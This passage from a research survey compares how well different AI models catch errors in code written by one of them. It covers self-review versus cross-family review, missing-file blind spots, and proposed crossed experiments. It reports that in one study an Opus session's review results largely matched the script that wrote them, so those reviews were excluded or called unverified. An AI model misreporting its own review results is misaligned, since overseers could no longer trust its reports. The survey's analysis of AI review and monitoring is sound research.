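Song compared ten review conditions, with three reviews of every artefact in each, for 900 sessions in total. In four conditions, Opus 4.6 reviewed artefacts it had written. It did so in the original conversation, a second time in that conversation, in a new session with the original request, or in a new session without it. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the artefacts with and without the request.

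In the main comparison, a new Opus session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, a model from a different developer, found 64. Together they found 85. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected if the reviews had been independent.

Reviews by the same model overlapped somewhat more than reviews by different models. Of the errors that at least one of two reviewers found, both found an average of 52% when the reviewers were two new Opus sessions, 46% for Opus and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors than the other, which probably explains part of the low figure for Gemini.

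One Opus review plus one GPT-5.4 review beat two Opus reviews by 14 points, but much of that lead may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being unrelated to Opus. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artefacts with complete records, they found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and the 95% interval for the mixed pair's lead runs from about −2 to 10 points.

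On the Python modules, Opus had an F1 score of 40.7% when it looked for its own errors in new sessions, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 given the same information. GPT-5.4 scored higher overall. The results for code alone don't support the idea that Opus was blind to its own errors, although they cover just ten modules containing 50 errors.

Song's audit of his records gives further reasons for caution. He did not keep the raw output of the Opus reviews. The session that ran them transcribed the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so he excluded that run and calls the remaining Opus reviews unverified. The artefact files don't record which model wrote them, and nothing records which folder GPT-5.4 could read during its reviews.

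The Opus results also varied widely, with three runs in new sessions finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The main comparison uses the first. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30% to 43%, so the finding that mixed pairs do better is more reliable than the size of their lead. Mahmud also advises teams to combine different models instead of asking one repeatedly, which seems sensible for finding more faults, whether the benefit comes from lineage or strength.

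### When the reviewer lacks the necessary file

Models can also miss the same fault because none of them had the information needed to recognise it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this on text by changing only what a judge could see. In one example, an assistant with three passages about building costs told a user that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

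Access to the source material affected accuracy more than the choice among three judges did, even though one judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one benchmark, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

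Kumar and colleagues work for a company, did not test code, and got most of their numerical predictions wrong. But their basic result applies directly to cross-file faults. If an evaluator gave only parcel.py to ten models from ten developers, all ten would probably miss the postage fault, and every model would appear to have the same weakness.

The problem is less obvious when the detector is an agent that chooses which files to open. Suppose a set contains 100 faults that each require reading two files to detect. A detector from the generator's family finds 45, and one from another family finds 60. The first detector opened both files for 50 of the faults, and the second for 67. Each therefore found about 90% of the faults for which it had opened both files, so the 15-point gap comes almost entirely from which files they chose to open.

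Related models may well search in similar ways, so they could still share a tendency to miss bugs because they don't open the necessary files. But the remedy would be to make the detector read more files, not to replace the model. To tell this weakness apart from a failure to recognize the bug in files the detector has read, an evaluator should record which files each detector opens, then repeat the test with the necessary files supplied. The evaluator should also include several irrelevant files so that the selection doesn't reveal where to look. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the detection rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

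Sometimes no file contains the information needed to identify a fault. In Dong's study of short functions, reviewers from three families never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty ones. For 44 of these, two model raters agreed that the written specification did not settle what the function should return. They judged this after seeing the results, and one of them was the agent that had run the experiments, so the figure is tentative. Reviewers also flagged many other functions with unclear specifications, so a vague specification doesn't guarantee a miss. Evaluators should still confirm that the code and documents given to the detector contain enough to identify the fault before they count a miss as a blind spot.

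### The experiment that would settle it

A brief search found no study that tests each of several detectors on multi-file faults planted by each of several generators and includes human-written faults for comparison. The closest studies each lack at least two of these features. The table includes *Tricky²*, Granger and colleagues' collection of bugs written by humans and by models in the same programs.

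| Study | Planted by a model | Several generators | Several detectors | Faults across files | Human-written faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | No, accidental | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dong | No, accidental | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Tricky²* | Yes | Yes, both from OpenAI | No | No | Yes |

Researchers in other fields have run large crossed experiments. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) pairs 15 generators with 15 detectors, but the task is to recognise machine-written text. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) uses six models and tests detectors trained on records of AI agents' behaviour. Those detectors were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on and 49.2% of the time on the others, about as good as guessing. Neither experiment measures whether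 a reviewer can find a fault in source code, but both show that testing every pairing is practical.

Human-written faults would help show whether a detector is weak on one generator's faults or on cross-file faults in general. Suppose a detector from the same model family as the generator finds 60% of the generator's faults and 70% of the human-written ones, while a detector from another family finds 75% and 72%. The same-family detector trails by 15 points on the generator's faults but only 2 on the human-written ones, so about 13 points of the gap are specific to that generator. If the same pattern appeared with several families, and every detector had read the same files, the most likely explanation would be a blind spot shared by models of the same family.
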